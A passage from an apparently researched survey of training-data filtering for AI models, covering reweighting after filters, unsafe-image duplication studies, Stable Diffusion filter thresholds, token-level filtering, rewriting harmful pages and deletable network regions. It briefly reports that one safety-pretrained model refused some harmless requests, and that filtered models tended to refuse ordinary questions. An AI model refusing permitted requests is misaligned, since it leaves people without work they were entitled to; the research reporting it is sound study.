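The filter alone cuts the explicit share by a factor of 47, but the filter with the weights cuts it by only a factor of 5. Leaving the explicit images out of the target distribution halves the damage.

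Weights that vary from image to image could be worse. A classifier like OpenAI's gives the most weight to the remaining images that look most like the removed ones, and those are probably the explicit images the filter missed. If the classifier gives one of these a 95% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. OpenAI did not report testing whether its reweighted model produced more explicit images.

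The effect would be much smaller for the average skews that researchers have measured. For example, C4's pages in African American English would get a weight of about 1.5, so each harmful page among them would count as 1.5 pages. The danger is greatest for narrow kinds of material that the filter removed almost completely.

Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem for classifiers trained with extra weight on high-loss examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) found that these methods do even worse when the wrong labels are concentrated in small groups. A harmful item that passes a filter has also been mislabelled, and these errors may be concentrated in the kinds of content that get the largest weights.

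### Training on extra copies of unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million AI-generated pictures, of which a safety classifier had flagged 96,000, or 1.2%. They removed all the flagged images for one model and added copies of them for two others, raising the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%.

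They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to produce unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images (%) | Average appearances of each unsafe image | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts (%) | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6 | 8.6 | 29.2 | 0.5 |

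Copying an image acts much like giving it extra weight, so these results suggest what would happen if a developer upweighted the unsafe images a filter missed. Including each unsafe image about four times instead of once raised unsafe outputs by 5.4 points on adversarial prompts. Doubling the number of copies added only one more point. The copies made no measurable difference on harmless prompts, so ordinary users might never notice the problem.

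The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 images into a dataset of a million, which again made their share 9.6%, and 26.2% of outputs were unsafe. When they had used copies to reach that share in the larger dataset, the figure was 26.4%. This fits the earlier argument that a generator divides its probability among examples in proportion to their weights. Training for twice as long at a fixed share of 0.6% hardly changed the result.

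The researchers also fitted a curve to their results. If it holds for much smaller shares than they tested, the explicit images in the example above would raise the rate of unsafe outputs by about 2.8 percentage points without a filter, 0.04 points with the filter alone and 0.6 points with both the filter and reweighting. Reweighting would then undo about a fifth of the filter's benefit.

That estimate is rough, partly because some kinds of unsafe image affect outputs more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Nudity and sexual content also tracked the unsafe share most closely across the models. A developer who upweights images of women to compensate for a sexual-content filter would therefore amplify the filter's misses in the most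 sensitive categories.

Even without reweighting, filtering does not fully prevent unsafe images. The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of prompts. Fine-tuning it on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures raised that rate to 25.3%, a larger increase than the extra copies caused.

### More precise filters and looser thresholds

A more precise filter leaves less skew to correct. Developers can make a filter more precise by adding a classifier after a word list, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, or by training it on more dialects, as Kim, Choi and Kim did. If they can't improve the classifier, they can loosen its threshold, but this will let more harmful text through.

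Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, changed its safety filter in 2022. It had used a classifier from LAION, the organization that had assembled the images, to filter adult content out of version 2.0's training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new data improved pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter.

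According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers trained version 2.0 only on images with an estimated probability of being unsafe below 0.1. For version 2.1, they raised the limit to 0.98 and trained the 2.0 base model for another 220,000 steps, about 16% as many as it had already taken. The higher limit let back in images that reweighting could not have restored, such as one with a score of 0.5.

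Stability AI said that version 2.1 drew people better, including their anatomy and hands. It published no counts by gender or any other group, so its account doesn't show whether the looser filter also corrected a skew between groups.

The looser filter did not visibly reduce safety in one test. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 image generators on more than 4,700 real user prompts that were unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. On the sexual prompts, the chance of an inappropriate image was 29% for version 1.5, 23% for 2.0 and 22% for 2.1.

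This is weaker evidence than it seems, because version 2.1 had done most of its training on strictly filtered data, and a model trained from scratch with the looser threshold might behave differently. One of the two detectors also flagged some unobjectionable pictures, which could hide a small change in explicit ones. The strict filter had only a modest effect on these prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) found that from version 1.4 to 2.0, the chance of an inappropriate image fell from 35% to 29% on sexual prompts but rose from 39% to 40% overall.

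People who wanted explicit images seem to have avoided version 2. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" found 128 results for the 2.x models, compared with more than 179,000 for 1.x and 300,000 for the later SDXL. The 2.x figure includes the looser version 2.1. These are raw totals, so they also reflect how popular each model was.

Friedrich and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate of how much a stricter filter reduces unsafe outputs. They compared two datasets of 769,000 images, one limited to images that all four safety classifiers rated safe and the other to images that at least one rated safe. The rate of unsafe outputs was 13.8% with the strict rule and 15.3% with the looser one. Applied to the full collection, the strict rule discarded another 14.7% of the images. A developer might reasonably accept a rise of 1.5 points to keep that many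 images, especially if the strict rule removes some groups more than others, which the researchers did not measure.

With text, keeping more data does not always improve a model's general ability. In experiments for *Dolma* (2024), a loose threshold for toxic content removed 5.5% to 7.3% of web text and a strict one removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did worse on standard tests when trained with the loose threshold than with the strict one. These tests measure little about how models handle dialects or small groups, so the strict filter could have improved the scores while making the skew worse.

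A developer who loosens a filter can also move some of the protection to a later stage, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. An early version sometimes produced suggestive images for harmless prompts, such as someone enjoying a picnic, most noticeably with women. OpenAI does not say that the looser filters caused this. It added a classifier to check finished images and a method that steers the generator away from suggestive content when the classifier flags an image. In the released version, such content appeared for 0.7% of test prompts designed to provoke it. These safeguards work when the model runs on the company's own computers, but people who download a model can switch them off.

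A developer can also set a different threshold for each group. If a filter keeps 90% of the text in one dialect and 95% in another, the developer could loosen it for the first dialect until it also keeps 95%. This requires reliable dialect labels, and if the extra text removed from the first dialect was in fact harmful, loosening the filter would let more harmful text in.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

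When a filter removes a whole document because of one passage, it also removes the harmless text around that passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filtering individual tokens instead. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while preserving biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while preserving related science.

They trained a small classifier to judge each token in context, since "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term. They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but does not learn to predict them, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

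Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology knowledge than filtering documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering also removed medical knowledge far more thoroughly. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

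In a separate test, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) found a less clear advantage. They used the same medical task and trained models with about a billion parameters, removing 20% of the text by document or by token. The table shows how much each method raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to return to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

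| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to undo (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge but also did more than twice as much damage to knowledge of biology. For both kinds of filtering, the loss on medicine rose about three times as much as the loss on biology. Rathi and Radford adjusted the thresholds so that the methods they compared removed the same amount of medical knowledge, so these results don't contradict theirs. But a developer who switches to token filtering without adjusting the threshold may lose more neighbouring knowledge.

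The suppression in the last row uses some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting them. This removed the most medical knowledge, and only slightly more biology knowledge than document filtering alone. It also made the medical knowledge about 20 times harder to restore, which matters most for models that anyone can download and fine-tune.

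Neither study measured effects on dialects or groups of people. In principle, token filtering could help a lot where a word list now deletes whole pages. A page in African American English that contains one forbidden word would lose only that word, so the dialect's share of the data would barely change. But results for medical knowledge may not carry over to offensive language. Rathi and Radford cite earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity. A model trained on few examples of slurs in context might also be worse at distinguishing abuse from friendly or reclaimed uses.

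Token filtering had one safety advantage that the researchers did not expect. They taught the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The models trained with token removal then refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones, while those trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

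### Rewriting harmful text

Some harmful pages contain information that a developer would like to keep. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a language model rewrite such pages instead of deleting them. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, which misses less harmful text. The language model then turned harmful material into formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, and added context about why the content was sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens.

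One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. Rewriting can therefore reduce the loss of overlap by keeping subjects that a filter would remove entirely.

Rewriting a text can't fully replace the original. The published opening of the conversation explains that the postcard is a painful reminder of history, but it mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. Rewriting is also a poor way to preserve a dialect, because the new text is in the language model's own style. If a filter wrongly flagged a page in African American English, rewriting it might keep the subject but lose the dialect, which would become as rare in the training data as if the developer had deleted the page.

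Maini and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without their methods. The model did no worse on standard language tests, but it refused some harmless requests. Besides rewriting pages, the researchers used the most harmful ones to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag and had the model avoid text likely to lead to that tag. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show how safe rewriting would be on its own. A rewritten page could still teach a model something dangerous if it kept the key details.

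### Putting unwanted knowledge where it can be deleted

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) kept the unwanted material in the training data but confined what the model learned from it to a small part of the network, which they deleted after training.

The method sorts examples into three groups. Examples labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved part of the network. For examples labelled as safe, the method switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Examples with uncertain labels train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

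The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed items. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model but left some Spanish stories unlabeled, as if they had missed them. With ordinary filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. With the new method, the missed stories still mostly changed the reserved part of the model, so deleting that part removed more of the Spanish. The model's English was slightly worse than with filtering.

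This addresses the same weakness that makes upweighting risky, which is that the filter misses some harmful items. If a missed item mainly changes parameters that the developer will later delete, upweighting it should do less damage. Nobody has tested that combination, and upweighting might instead push more of the unwanted knowledge into the rest of the network.

The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, or on the neighbouring subjects alone, their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. The method therefore reduces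 the loss of neighbouring knowledge, but the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

The deletion was about as hard to undo as filtering. Fine-tuning the model back to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million with the weak one. Undoing a standard method for removing knowledge after training took only 13 million. The model still has the unwanted knowledge before the deletion, so a developer who keeps a copy of that version has to protect it.

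Shilov and colleagues did not test the method on dialects or social groups, and the method would do little for harmless text that a classifier confidently labels as harmful. If a classifier mistook a dialect for abuse, the model would learn that dialect mostly in the reserved part and lose it when that part is deleted. Developers could reduce this problem by treating borderline documents as uncertain, which would let the whole network learn from them, but it would then learn from some harmful text too.
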